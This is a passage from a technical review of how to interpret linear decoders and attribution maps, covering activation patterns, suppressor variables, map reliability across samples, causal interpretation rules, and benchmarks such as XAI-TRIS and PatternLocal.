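Even when a decoder's output correlates 0.98 with the signal, the heartbeat channel's value in the activation pattern is more than a quarter of channel 1's. Only a tenth of the heartbeat remains in the output, but the heartbeat is so strong that the covariance is still sizeable. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend judging a pattern together with the decoder's accuracy on new data, which indicates whether the pattern is worth interpreting.

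The term $\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, s)$ matters when the noise varies with the signal. The theorem assumes that noise is uncorrelated with the decoder's output, but this doesn't keep such noise out of the pattern, because the formula assigns everything that varies with the output to the pattern and only the remainder to noise. Suppose people blink slightly more often in one of two conditions. A channel over the relevant brain area has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with the condition, while a channel near the eyes has a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.1. If the condition has a standard deviation of 1, the covariances are 0.8 and 2, so the eye channel dominates the map.

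Haufe and colleagues say this result is technically not wrong, since the blinks do vary with the condition. For such cases they suggest looking at correlations or running a searchlight analysis, which trains a separate decoder on the small neighbourhood around each voxel and maps the accuracies. But correlation did worse than covariance in their simulation, where the distractor was unrelated to the task, so the better measure depends on the noise.

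A second brain process can cause the same trouble as the blinks. If it has the pattern $a_2$, the same variance as the wanted signal and a correlation of ρ with it, then even a perfect decoder of the wanted signal yields the pattern $a + \rho a_2$. For example, if people in an experiment mostly press the left button after a red picture, the pattern for the button press will include visual areas. Such correlations can come from how the brain works or from poor experimental design, and no analysis of the data can tell which. A decoder that estimates both signals can separate their patterns through the factor $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$, but the result becomes less stable as the correlation gets stronger. Haufe and colleagues consider merged patterns still interpretable, because every channel they highlight is statistically associated with the signal.

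Linearity can fail too. If a channel records $s^2$ and *s* is symmetric around zero, their covariance is zero, even though *s* completely determines the channel's value. In EEG, the linear model holds only for raw voltages, but many researchers first convert these into the power of a rhythm, which involves squaring. Haufe and colleagues warn that a linear model of such data cannot recover the underlying sources.

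A trustworthy activation pattern also requires enough data. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding*, Kia (2016) calls the method theoretically sound but considers its practical use limited because a covariance matrix is hard to estimate from small samples. A decoder with a single output requires only the covariance of each channel with that output, which for 64 channels means 64 numbers instead of the 2,080 distinct entries of the full matrix.

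Overfitting is the greater danger. When channels outnumber recordings, a least-squares decoder can reproduce its training labels exactly, and a pattern computed on the same recordings then contains every chance correlation between channels and labels. With 200 people, chance correlations are typically about 0.07. *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition* computes its patterns from predictions for people the model was not trained on, which keeps memorised labels out of the patterns.

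### The least-squares case

The pattern of a least-squares decoder is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target, and the reason takes only a few lines to derive. Such a decoder minimises the average squared error $\mathrm{E}[(w^\top x - y)^2]$ for a target *y*, with all variables centred at zero. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to *w* is zero, which gives $\Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$ and hence $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$. Putting this into the one-signal formula yields

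$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})} = \frac{\Sigma_x\Sigma_x^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}.$$

The inverse covariance matrix, which made the weights hard to read, cancels. Each channel's value depends on the other channels only through the common factor. Linear discriminant analysis is a special case, because least squares produces the same weights when the target is $1/N_+$ for the $N_+$ examples of one class and $-1/N_-$ for the $N_-$ examples of the other.

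A penalty on the weights breaks the equivalence. For ridge regression, the pattern is proportional to

$$\Sigma_x(\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y).$$

The covariance map is a sum of contributions from the data's principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of channels. A ridge pattern keeps the fraction $v/(v+\lambda)$ of the contribution from a direction with variance *v*, so it leaves high-variance directions almost unchanged and nearly removes low-variance ones. The result is a smoothed version of the channel-by-channel map.

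### Does the pattern describe the model or the data?

An activation pattern that a researcher can get without training a decoder seems to describe the data and not the model. It does not show which channels a decoder functionally depends on. If two channels are exact copies, and one decoder uses only the first while another uses only the second, their outputs agree on every recording and their patterns are identical. Yet unplugging the first channel disables only the first decoder. A channel can also have a large value in the pattern when its weight is zero, just as body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not have it as an input.

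The pattern still contains some information about the model, because it is computed from the decoder's output, not the target. In the heartbeat table, the covariance with the true signal is (1, 0) in every row, but the patterns differ because some decoders let more of the heartbeat through. A channel that covaries with the output but not with the target can therefore reveal that a decoder is faulty. For an unpenalised least-squares decoder, this comparison works only on new data, because the pattern and the covariance with the target are always proportional on the training data.

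A researcher who wants to know about both properties needs a second measure. *Predicting long-term outcome in anorexia nervosa* describes a classifier that uses measures of brain structure as features to separate patients from healthy people. The paper computes the activation pattern as each feature's correlation with the classifier's risk score, so the sign shows whether high or low values are typical of patients. To find features with information that the others lack, it adds permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across people and records the effect on the model's performance. Together, the two methods can also reveal suppressors, because shuffling a suppressor harms the predictions even though its value in the pattern is close to zero.

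### How well maps replicate in new samples

An interpretation is of little use if training on another group of people would produce a different map. Tian and Zalesky (2021) tested this in *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, using fMRI recordings of young adults at rest. The features were 70,500 connections, each the correlation between the activity of two brain regions. They repeatedly drew 400 unrelated people, split them into halves of 200, trained a model on each half and compared the two maps.

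Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, did the same with 5,260 children, 87,571 connections and 36 measures of behaviour. Both papers score agreement by an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical maps and around 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages for ridge regression:

| Target | People per half | Weights | Patterns |
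|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 200 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Vocabulary | 200 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Overall cognition | 200 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Sex | 200 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 16 cognitive measures | about 2,630 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 9 personality measures | about 2,630 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 11 mental health measures | about 2,630 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Patterns replicate better than weights in every row. With kernel ridge regression, a variant based on the similarity between people, the agreement for cognition in the larger study was 0.75 for patterns and 0.16 for weights. Patterns from 200 children were more reliable than weights from 2,630. Lasso weights, in which an L1 penalty selects a few connections, hardly replicated, with an agreement of 0.02 for cognition. Chen and colleagues recommend against interpreting regression weights even in samples of several thousand.

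In the smaller study, even the activation patterns were unreliable. In one pair of halves, the pattern for fluid intelligence was positive in the temporal cortex in one half, and in the prefrontal cortex and striatum in the other. Using larger brain regions raised agreement between the weights from below 0.1 with 300 networks to above 0.3 with 15, but made predictions 9% to 45% less accurate.

Earlier papers had reported much higher reliability because they compared maps from different rounds of cross-validation. In tenfold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their people. When Tian and Zalesky compared maps between rounds, agreement exceeded 0.98, but agreement between independent halves was still poor.

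The two papers report different results for the simplest alternative, which is to test each connection separately against the target. Tian and Zalesky found that these test statistics were the most reliable maps, though still below 0.4. In the larger study they reached 0.58 for cognition, well below the patterns from kernel ridge regression. That gap is surprising at first, because a least-squares pattern is just a map of these single-connection relationships. Chen and colleagues suspect that predicted scores are more reliable than measured ones because the penalty pulls the predictions towards the average. But shrinking all predictions by the same factor would only rescale the map. Based on the ridge formula, a more specific reason may be that the penalty removes the directions with little variance, where estimates are noisiest.

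If so, part of the high agreement comes from the brain data rather than the target. Two heavily smoothed maps can match because both follow the few directions in which people's connections vary most. This would also explain why agreement between patterns fluctuated more than agreement between weights in Tian and Zalesky's data. For fluid intelligence, the standard deviation of agreement over repeated splits was 0.25 for ridge patterns and 0.04 for weights. When one direction dominates both maps, they agree strongly if its sign is the same in both halves and disagree strongly if it differs.

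Chen and colleagues prove that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a correct map. They split the expected squared error of a map into its variance across samples and its bias, the distance between the average map and the truth. Reliability concerns only the variance. An extreme penalty, for example, would shrink all weights to almost zero in every sample, making the map perfectly reliable but wrong. Stable errors also occurred in the 64-channel simulation, where dataset after dataset produced filters with large weights in the corner that had no signal.

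Kia similarly divides interpretability into reproducibility and representativeness, which is closeness to the true solution. Kia defines this solution as the weight vector of an ideal decoder and assumes that the vector is physiologically plausible. The heartbeat example violates this assumption because its ideal weights are (1, −1).

When the true pattern is unknown, some researchers use a pattern from a large sample as the reference. *Multilayer meta-matching*, for instance, examines whether pre-training on other datasets might distort the interpretation of a model. It trains kernel ridge regression on a full dataset without pre-training and uses the resulting pattern as "pseudo ground truth". Agreement with this reference shows that the predictions of both models covary with the same connections, but it cannot reveal a bias that both share.

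### Are raw weights sometimes good enough?

In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) object that Haufe and colleagues' examples are specific cases with a weak signal. They tested classifiers on semi-simulated data, which combine real brain noise with an artificial signal. The noise was recorded from electrodes inside an epilepsy patient's skull (electrocorticography) while the patient rested for five minutes with eyes closed. Of the 64 electrodes, 38 gave usable data.

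The researchers divided the recording into trials of two fictitious conditions, A and B. After cleaning, 60 trials of A and 56 of B remained. They then added a smooth bump lasting about a second to the high-frequency power in condition A. They varied the number of channels with the bump from 2 to 38 and its height from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average B trace. They call this multiple the signal-to-noise ratio.

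They trained two classifiers for each combination. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Sparse multiple kernel learning (MKL) also learns how much each channel contributes and pushes many of these contributions to zero. Signal-free channels ranked too high only when the signal-to-noise ratio was low, and less often with MKL. Averaged over all combinations, the cosine similarity between a channel's overall weight and its signal was 0.84 for the SVM and 0.72 for MKL. (The paper labels these values distances but treats higher ones as better.) For single time points, the similarity was lower, at 0.66 and 0.58. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, at signal-to-noise ratios above 4, so it is not a perfect reference either.

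Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted as a proxy for the signal, and that signal-free channels are unlikely to be among the ten highest-ranked, especially when the signal is strong and widespread. How widespread it is matters because an SVM ranks every channel. If only two of the 38 channels contain the signal, at least eight of the top ten do not. If 30 contain it, even a random ranking would put only about two signal-free channels in the top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda note that in real recordings of this kind, often only 2% to 20% of channels respond to a given condition.

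A strong signal also doesn't make weights readable for every classifier. In LDA, if the difference in means becomes ten times larger, all weights grow tenfold, so a suppressor's weight stays the same relative to the others. An SVM, however, is trained only to separate the training trials by a wide gap. When the classes are far apart compared with the noise, the direction of the widest gap is close to the difference in means, and cancelling noise widens the gap only a little. This probably explains much of the result.

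The study acknowledges that it also did not vary how strongly the noise was correlated between channels, although this correlation is what creates suppressors. It adds that it is not easy to tell which combination of signal strength and sparsity a real dataset has. The experiment shows that weights are not always misleading, but someone with a new weight map still needs a pattern or a single-channel test to know whether that map is misleading.

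### From association to cause

Even a correct pattern establishes only an association. Whether one may conclude that a stimulus caused the activity, or that the activity caused a response, depends on the experiment. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, work out what each kind of model permits. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, and a feature is relevant in it if it has a statistical association with the condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from all features together. A feature is relevant in it if removing the feature makes the best possible decoder worse. The rules also cover nonlinear models:

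| Relevant in encoding | Relevant in decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | not tested | effect of the stimulus | possibly a cause |
| no | not tested | not an effect | not a cause |
| not tested | yes or no | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| yes | no | indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| no | yes | context | context |

Encoding models of stimuli support the clearest conclusions because the experimenter can randomize the stimuli. Nothing else can then influence both the stimulus and the brain activity, so an association between them must mean that the stimulus affects the activity. A person's responses can't be randomized, so an association between activity and response might come from a hidden process that drives both.

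Decoding models alone are inconclusive for two reasons, both of which appeared in the Gaussian example. When the means differ by (3, 0), channel 2 is relevant for decoding but is not an effect of the stimulus. Weichwald and colleagues say such a feature "provides brain state context" and object to calling it a confound, because it can help uncover causal structure.

When the means differ by (3.4, −1), channel 2 has zero weight even though the stimulus affects it. The noise covariances imply that channel 2 falls by 0.30/1.02 = 0.294 for each unit that channel 1 rises. A rise of 3.4 in channel 1 therefore predicts the full drop of 1 in channel 2, so channel 2 gives the decoder no information beyond what channel 1 provides. These values are consistent with a chain in which the stimulus acts on channel 1, which in turn acts on channel 2.

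Weichwald and colleagues combined encoding and decoding models in an EEG experiment in which 17 people followed on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan an arm movement. For each person, they measured the strength of the alpha rhythm in six components of the signal. All six were relevant in encoding, so the instruction affected all of them. Only two were relevant in decoding, one from the sensorimotor cortex and one from the visual cortex. They conclude that the instruction affected at least one of these two directly and the other four indirectly. "Directly" here means only that none of the other measured components lies between the instruction and the affected component.

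This conclusion depends on treating a failure to find relevance as evidence of irrelevance. A component counted as irrelevant if its *p*-value across people exceeded 0.10, and one of the four reached only 0.126, so a larger experiment might change its classification. The rules also assume that causal influences never cancel exactly, because exact cancellation would hide a real effect.

The pattern formula turns a linear decoder into an encoding model, so a researcher with a decoder can in principle apply the combined rules. However, a zero in the pattern means only that there is no linear relationship, which implies independence if all variables are jointly Gaussian, but not in general.

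### What carries over to deep networks

The theorem requires only that the outputs be weighted sums of the inputs, regardless of what happens to those outputs afterwards. The formula $\Sigma_x W\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$ therefore applies exactly to the spatial filters in an early layer of a convolutional network for EEG. As with the MEG networks, the covariances must be computed from the data that enter the filters. If some filters are redundant, $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ has no inverse, and one can instead compute the covariance of each filter's output with the electrodes separately. The resulting map shows where that output appears on the scalp, but not whether it is related to the target or whether later layers use it.

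The last layer of many networks is also linear. *A deep joint-learning proteomics model for diagnosis of six conditions* describes a network that detects conditions associated with dementia from proteins. Before the final step, the network represents each person by a list of internal numbers called embeddings. Because the network combines the embeddings linearly, the paper rates their importance by their covariance with the predicted probability of each condition. This covariance doesn't measure the importance of individual proteins, which reach the embeddings through nonlinear layers. For proteins, the paper reports how much the prediction error grew when one protein at a time was shuffled across participants, which tests functional dependence.

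Getting an activation pattern for a whole network requires fitting a forward model, most simply by linearly regressing each input on the output. Chen and colleagues did this for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and noted that it gives only a partial, linear interpretation. The forests' patterns for cognition agreed between halves of the data at 0.76, while a standard importance score for random forests agreed at only 0.01.

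A linear fit misses any relationship without a linear trend. If a network's output is $x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, the fitted slope is zero. The feature importance ranking measure detects this input, because the average output changes with the value of $x_1$. But if the output is $x_1x_2$, where the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, that measure misses both inputs. The average output is zero whether $x_1$ is 1 or −1, and the same holds for $x_2$, although flipping the sign of either input changes the output's sign.

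## Benchmarks with suppressor variables: attribution maps against a known answer

Computing an activation pattern requires training data, but many attribution methods for deep networks use only the model and one input. The simplest is the gradient, which for a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ is the weight $w_i$ for each input $x_i$. A saliency map therefore shows the magnitudes of the extraction filter's weights, including the large ones on channels without signal. Guided backpropagation also reduces to the weights for a linear model. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values multiply each weight by the input's difference from a baseline or average, which rescales a suppressor's score but seldom makes it zero.

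Stefan Haufe's group in Berlin has used this fact to build a series of tests in which the features that carry the signal are known beforehand.

### Two variables, one without signal

The smallest test has two inputs. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how popular methods score them. The label *z* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

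$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The noise terms are Gaussian, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation *c*. Only $x_1$ contains the label, but $x_2$ helps predict the noise in $x_1$. The best estimate of $\eta_1$ from $x_2$ is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. The optimal classifier subtracts this estimate from $x_1$, so its weights are proportional to $(1, -c\,s_1/s_2)$.

With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the second weight is −0.8 × √1.6 = −1.01, slightly larger in magnitude than the first. Using $x_2$ reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288 and the error rate from 13% to 3%. The size of the weight also depends on the units of $x_2$, so recording $x_2$ in units that make its values ten times smaller makes its weight ten times larger.

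With the weights scaled to length 1, the methods give these scores:

| Method | $x_1$ (signal) | $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0), or interventional Shapley values, at the input (1, 1) | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error when the variable's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error when the variable is shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
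| Covariance with the output (unscaled activation pattern) | 0.91 | 0 |
| Feature importance ranking measure | above 0 | 0 |

Two other popular methods also credit the suppressor. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates random variations of an input, records the model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. If the original model is linear, LIME roughly recovers its weights, including the suppressor's. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, and here that change alters both variables by almost the same amount.

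The methods that give $x_2$ a zero consider what happens to the output when $x_2$ takes a certain value in real data. If $x_2$ is one unit higher, $x_1$ is on average 1.01 units higher, and the two effects on the output cancel. Wilming and colleagues point out that all these methods use the statistics of the training data. That isn't sufficient, because observational Shapley values also use them and still credit $x_2$, as they did with age in the blood pressure example. Shapley values that divide up $R^2$, the share of variance explained, give $x_2$ a zero if they use the full model alone, but not if they use a new model trained for every subset of features.

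### The linear benchmark

Wilming and colleagues had already run a larger test in the 2021 paper that proposed statistical association as a criterion for importance. They generated 8 by 8 pixel images by adding together a class-dependent signal, a distractor and correlated noise. The layout was the same as in the simulated brain recordings described earlier. The right half of the image contained no signal, so any importance assigned to it was an error.

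For each of five signal strengths, they created 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the greatest strength, where the signal made up 8% of the mixture, the classifiers were almost perfect. The main score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel ranks above a randomly chosen pixel without signal. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect map. A second score measured how many of the highest-ranked pixels held signal. It didn't penalise a map for omitting signal pixels, because a model need not use them all.

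Activation patterns and the feature importance ranking measure came close to a perfect score when the signal was strongest. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6, barely better than guessing. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation assigned much more importance to the upper right corner, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left, which held only the signal. In a harder version with the signal only in the upper left, classifiers had to rely more on the distractor corner, and the methods became worse at rejecting suppressors.

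The ranking of the methods depends largely on the choice of answer key. The key marks pixels where the signal's pattern is nonzero, and an activation pattern estimates exactly that pattern. Permutation importance measures how much the classifier's accuracy depends on a pixel, so its low score is little indication of how well it measures that dependence. The benchmark does show that someone who looks for class-related pixels in these maps will often pick the wrong ones. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their numbers hold elsewhere, since the effect of suppressors may differ considerably between applications.

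### Tetromino shapes on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to nonlinear problems. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes known from the game Tetris. A model has to sort the images into two classes:

| Task | Difference between the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | a T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
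| Multiplicative | the same shapes, which now scale the background's brightness |
| Moving | a T or an L, at a random position and rotation |
| XOR | both shapes always present, with equal signs (both bright or both dark) or with opposite signs |

Each task came with three backgrounds: independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, and grey versions of photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because a model can estimate the background under a shape from the pixels around it. Models benefit from these suppressors. In the linear task, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy on smoothed backgrounds with a signal strength of 0.02, but only 90% on independent noise with a stronger signal of 0.03.

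The paper compared sixteen attribution methods on three types of model. It also included four baselines that don't use the model, among them random numbers and the Laplace filter, a simple formula for finding edges. One score was the share of a map's total importance that fell on the shapes. Another was the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one would have to move the importance to put all of it on the shapes.

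The maps were usually worse on smoothed backgrounds than on independent noise, as one would expect if suppressors attract importance. No method was best overall. On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them in the moving and XOR tasks. The maps also depended heavily on the type of network. In the moving task with smoothed backgrounds, a fully connected network classified 99.5% of images correctly and a convolutional network 100%, but the convolutional network's maps were much more accurate.

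The Laplace filter scores well because tetrominoes have sharp edges, even though it has no access to the model and so can't explain it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes in the moving task stand out more than objects usually do in realistic problems. A good score on this benchmark therefore shows that a map found the shape, but not that the map reflects what the model computed.

A more basic problem with the XOR task is that its answer key conflicts with the earlier definition, which the paper treats as equivalent. Under that definition, a pixel is important if it is statistically associated with the class. But in both classes, each pixel in the T or the L is bright in half of the images and dark in the other half. No shape pixel alone carries any information about the class, so by the earlier definition every pixel is unimportant and a blank map is correct. The answer key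 marks the shapes anyway, which is surely what most people would want. Wilming and colleagues had anticipated such cases, in which the information lies only in the dependencies between features. Testing one feature at a time for association with the target can't distinguish the pixels of an XOR shape from a suppressor, because neither shows any association alone.

### Is importance on a suppressor an error?

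Haufe and colleagues treat importance on a suppressor as a false positive. They argue that nearly everything people want from attribution maps depends on the highlighted features being associated with the target. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, describes a doctor who decides whether to trust a model's flu diagnosis after seeing that it was based on sneezing and headache. This check fails if the map may contain suppressors, because the doctor might reject an excellent model when the map highlights something unrelated to flu.

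The opposing view is that the model depends on the suppressor and that an attribution map should show this. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from its features. For the input (1, 1) in the two-variable model, $x_1$ contributes 0.70 and $x_2$ contributes −0.71, so the output is −0.01 and the model narrowly predicts class −1. The contribution from $x_1$ alone clearly favours the other class, so a map that assigns zero to $x_2$ cannot explain the prediction.

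The classifier's dependence on $x_2$ also matters if conditions change. Suppose a hospital replaces a device, and the noise in $x_2$ is no longer correlated with the noise in $x_1$. Using $x_2$ now adds noise instead of removing it, and the classifier's error rate rises from 3% to 19%, which is worse than the 13% it would have with $x_1$ alone. An activation pattern computed on the old data does not reveal this risk, whereas the weights show which input to monitor.

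Haufe and colleagues reply that correlated features cannot be manipulated independently, so changing one and holding the rest fixed creates inputs that the model would never receive. They point to models like the one for blood pressure and age, whose output stays the same when a healthy person grows older. This reply is convincing for changes that follow the usual pattern in the data, such as ageing, but weaker for a typing error or a broken sensor, which can change one number without affecting the rest.

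The more useful view therefore depends on the purpose. Both sides agree that functional dependence has some value for debugging. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to identify all the features a model uses so as to remove the others. A more common aim is to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the target in the training data for irrelevant reasons. In one well-known case, a watermark appeared mainly on pictures of one class. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark may also receive importance purely as a suppressor, and that attribution maps alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A model that relies on the watermark as a shortcut may fail when it disappears, while a model that only subtracts it may work just as well without it. A developer can tell the two apart by checking whether the watermark by itself predicts the class.

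The hiring model with a weight on sex raises the same difficulty. If the weight only removes the influence of sex from another feature, it makes the output less dependent on sex, and an auditor who demanded its removal could make the model less fair.

For scientific discovery, the association view is the better guide, as in the example of age and blood pressure. But testing one gene at a time for a link to a disease would also discard genes that matter only in combination, like the shapes in the XOR task. Finding such combinations is one of the main reasons to use a complex model.

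Changing a feature may not affect the label, even if the feature is associated with the label and the model depends on it. In the two-variable model, $x_1$ is a consequence of the label, so changing it changes the prediction but not the label, just as relieving a symptom doesn't cure the disease. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply recommendations derived from counterfactual explanations to the real-world target.

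### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

In 2018, Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues proposed two methods that bring activation patterns into deep networks. Both treat every unit in the network as a small linear decoder of the layer below:

1. Run the training data through the network. For each unit, compute how strongly each of its inputs covaries with its output. This gives the unit its own activation pattern *a*, alongside its weights *w*.
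2. For the image in question, start at the output and work backwards layer by layer, as when computing a gradient. A gradient calculation multiplies by the weights at each step. PatternNet multiplies by the patterns instead, and PatternAttribution by the products $w_i a_i$.

In the two-variable model, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), so both methods give the suppressor a zero. Both also scored best for individual images in the 64-pixel benchmark. However, Wilming and colleagues noticed that these maps hardly resembled the images they were supposed to explain. The maps looked almost the same for a single image as for the average over all images, which suggests that the statistics of the training set dominate them.

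This becomes a problem when the signal moves from image to image, because a pattern averaged over thousands of images can't show where the signal is in a particular one. In the tetromino benchmark, Clark and colleagues found that both methods did well in the linear task and best in the XOR task, where the shapes stay in place, but worse when the shapes moved.

Another limitation is that the result depends on how the network divides up its calculation, even when the calculation as a whole is the same. In the heartbeat example, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where the heartbeat *d* has four times the variance of the signal *s*. Suppose a linear network first computes $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and then outputs $h_1 - 2h_2$. Its output is still $x_1 - x_2 = s$, and the activation pattern of the whole network is still (1, 0). At the output unit, both methods correctly give $h_2$ no credit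 and pass all of it to $h_1$. But $h_1$ equals $s + 2d$, which is mostly heartbeat, so its own pattern is (0.53, 0.47), and almost half of the credit ends up on the channel without signal.

### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, avoid this difficulty by ignoring the network's internal structure. Their method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input by a linear model and converts that into an activation pattern:

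1. Simplify the input if necessary, for instance by dividing an image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels).
2. Use LIME or a similar method to find linear weights *w* that approximate the model near this input.
3. Apply these weights to the training examples, which gives each one an approximate output $\tilde{y} = w^\top x$.
4. Give each training example a further weight that is larger the closer it lies to the input. With these weights, regress the features on the approximate output, with a penalty λ for stability:

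$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{local}}(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{local}}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}$$

The regression uses the approximate output and not the true label, because otherwise the map would describe the task and not the model.

The paper illustrates the method with a small XOR problem. Two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ determine the class by whether their signs agree, and a distractor *d* contaminates the measurements:

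$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The ideal model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. Its gradient is $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ receives importance whenever the two signals differ. For $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, the gradient is (1, 2, 1). A linear model with these weights cancels the distractor in the training data, so its output is uncorrelated with $x_3$ and the pattern is (1, 2, 0).

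This derivation uses the covariance of the entire dataset, although step 4 calls for a local one. The difference matters. Among examples very close to a given input, the correlations between features largely disappear, and the pattern turns back into the weights. If all three sources have a variance of 1 and closeness follows a Gaussian curve, the formula without a penalty gives these results, scaled so that $x_2$ has the value 2:

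| Variance of the Gaussian curve | Attribution to $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ |
|---|---|
| unlimited (all data count equally) | 1.00, 2.00, 0 |
| 1 | 1.27, 2.00, 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.11, 2.00, 0.81 |
| close to zero | 1.00, 2.00, 1.00 |

Narrowing the neighbourhood makes the attribution map describe the specific input rather than the data in general, but the suppressor, which a wide neighbourhood removes, then receives attribution again. The right width depends on the problem. In the paper's simulation, PatternLocal's average attribution to $x_3$ was almost zero.

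On the tetromino images, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the XOR and moving tasks. But with moving shapes on smoothed backgrounds, it was no better than the edge filters and sometimes worse. In another XOR experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. PatternLocal's accuracy remained stable, while that of all other methods fell.

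These comparisons favour PatternLocal in one respect. The researchers tuned each method's settings to best match the known answer on separate validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, LIME had one, and several gradient methods had none. These settings, which include the neighbourhood width, cannot be tuned this way in a real application because there is no known answer.

The results are more mixed on brain scans with artificial lesions. Each scan contained three to five lesions, either compact or irregular, and a convolutional network had to tell which kind. The table shows the earth mover's distance and the share of importance outside the lesions; lower is better for both. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9, where the maximum possible score is 1.

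| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, top scores | Share outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.102 | 90% | 0.158 | 55% |

PatternLocal is hardly better than LIME when all scores count, and both are worse than the gradient methods. When only the top scores count, PatternLocal comes closest to the lesions, but most of its importance still lies outside them, partly because superpixels don't follow the lesions' outlines. The gradient methods place more of their top scores inside the lesions on average, though this varies greatly from scan to scan. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the comparison of top scores more realistic because people tend to look only at the brightest regions. They advise treating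 such maps as suggestive, not definitive, and caution that PatternLocal needs enough similar training examples in which the same pixel means roughly the same thing. This condition often holds for medical scans but often fails for ordinary photographs.

### Changing the data or adding causal knowledge

Suppressors exist because features are correlated, so one possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on 8-by-8 tetromino images with sixteen attribution methods. Three of the five, which transform all pixels together while changing each as little as possible, raised the average scores on smoothed backgrounds almost to the level for independent noise. The improvement was inconsistent across attribution methods and networks.

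In the two-variable model, the same three techniques fail to remove the suppressor's weight. Only partial regression succeeds, though it was among the least effective techniques on the images. It replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict. Predicting $x_1$ from $x_2$ and keeping the remainder gives $x_1 - c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, which is already the optimal classifier's output. This success is limited because the subtraction has only moved into the preprocessing, where the map no longer shows it, and the prediction still depends on the original $x_2$. Clark and colleagues conclude that removing correlations offers no fundamental protection. When the data contain more underlying sources than features, the transformation inevitably mixes signal and noise in the new features.

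*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) starts from the opposite problem, that testing features one at a time misses combinations such as the product of two variables at the end of the previous section. An importance measure should therefore consider each feature in the context of the others, but doing this with observed data assigns importance to the suppressors again.

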